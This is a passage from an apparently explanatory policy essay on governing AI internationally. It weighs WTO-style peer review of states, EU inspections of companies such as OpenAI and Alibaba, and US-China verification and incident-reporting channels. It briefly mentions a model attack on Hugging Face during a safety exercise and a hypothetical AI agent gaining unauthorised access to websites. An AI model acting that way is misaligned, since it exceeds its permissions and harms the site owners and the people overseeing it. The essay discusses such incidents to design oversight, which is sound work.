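The WTO reviews the trade policies of members with a larger share of world trade more often. It reviews the four largest traders every three years, the next 16 every five and most of the others every seven. The WTO's secretariat and the government under review write separate reports, and all members can ask questions.

An AI body could rank countries by the computing power on their territory or by how many highly capable models their companies had trained. The United States and China would get the most attention, even though the rule named neither. FATF's 2024 rule also gives priority to large financial sectors, but only after a country has failed the referral test. The AI body would review large actors more often even if no one had found a fault.

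Governments may tolerate the WTO's schedule because the reviews carry no penalty. Under the WTO agreement, they are not meant to be a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes. Large states would probably resist a three-year cycle if they could lose access to markets after each review. Frequent reviews also do not make reviewers more willing to criticize a powerful state, as the IMF's regular reviews of the United States before the financial crisis showed.

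Three years is also a long time in AI. The United States kept an outdated FATF rating on company ownership for about 19 months, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. A review body could add a short review whenever a government repealed a core rule or one of its companies caused a serious incident abroad. This would work better for repeals, which are public, than for incidents, which companies can hide and which someone would have to judge serious.

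### Inspecting companies instead of states

Inspectors who deal with companies do not have to tell a great power that it has failed, and they have better means of pressure. OpenAI or Alibaba can be fined and lose customers in Europe, and the European Commission can act without needing a vote from Washington or Beijing. American companies have accepted the principle of outside checks in the White House Accord, although each can choose its own auditor.

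A company's home government may still treat the penalty as an attack on itself. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Before fining an American developer heavily, the Commission would have to consider the EU's trade with the United States and its reliance on American defence. The Commission's officials might be lenient despite their professionalism, as IMF staff were when they softened their criticism of large members.

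The Commission also has authority only over companies that supply the EU market. A developer could keep its most capable model out of Europe or use it only internally. Models can do harm before anyone sells them, as the attack on Hugging Face during a safety exercise showed. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state's most dangerous projects could escape inspection.

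If many countries had their own inspectors, developers would face repeated requests for sensitive information and more chances of a leak. One international inspectorate would avoid the repetition, but it would need access to the most valuable secrets of both American and Chinese companies. Neither government is likely to allow that. The US Congress already lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections that might threaten national security, and a similar clause in an AI agreement could be used to block inspections of almost any leading developer.

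Checks on companies also don't show whether the government would act if a company misbehaved, which is what peer review is meant to establish. But if the Commission found that an American model had serious faults that American regulators had missed, it would learn something about those regulators without having to inspect them.

### Verification between the United States and China

The United States and China could inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Each would have a strong reason to look for violations, and neither would need a committee's permission to respond. The two countries are also more evenly matched in AI than in nuclear weapons.

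Near equality can also make an agreement difficult. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. The leader then worries that inspections will reveal how it stays ahead, and the follower worries that an agreement will keep it in second place. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

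An AI inspection could also reveal more than a warhead count did. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, but the same chips could train a dangerous model or run an online shop. To know which they were doing, inspectors would need some information about the work itself. Governments would have to trust technical methods that could, for example, confirm the size of a training run without exposing the model.

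The planned incident channel is a more modest beginning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each side would report on itself, but the other could sometimes check. If American investigators traced an intrusion to a Chinese agent that Beijing had not mentioned, they would know that China's reporting had failed. China could check American reporting in the same way.

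Other countries have reason to be wary of a purely bilateral system, because the two powers might agree to overlook each other's risks and concentrate on everyone else's. In May 2026 Bessent described the planned talks as a way "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", TAG24 reported. That is a sensible aim, and Trager and colleagues also see it as a common interest of the great powers, but it restrains third parties more than it restrains the United States or China. Publishing at least a summary of the notifications would let other governments see whether the two were also being strict with each other.

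### Keeping the states that matter most

Making a review stricter gives the United States and China another reason to stay out, but keeping it mild is a poor way to hold them in. The United States stopped attending the UN's human rights review even though the review could impose very little on it. But it has stayed in FATF despite low grades, and it admitted Russian inspectors to its missile bases in return for the same access to Russia's.

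An AI regime would therefore have to offer the United States and China something they cannot get alone. It could give each early warning of the other's accidents and some assurance that the other is not abandoning precautions to get ahead. It could also give China better access to chips, but the United States seems unwilling to grant that. Bessent told an audience in New York in November that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

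Other governments could start without the United States and China, building on the EU's market and existing rules. They would gain experience in reviewing one another and have a working standard ready if a serious accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. But such a group might spend years reviewing countries that train few of the most capable models. A short list of duties that the United States and China both accepted, such as reporting serious incidents and testing models before release, would reduce the risk more than a demanding code that neither had signed.
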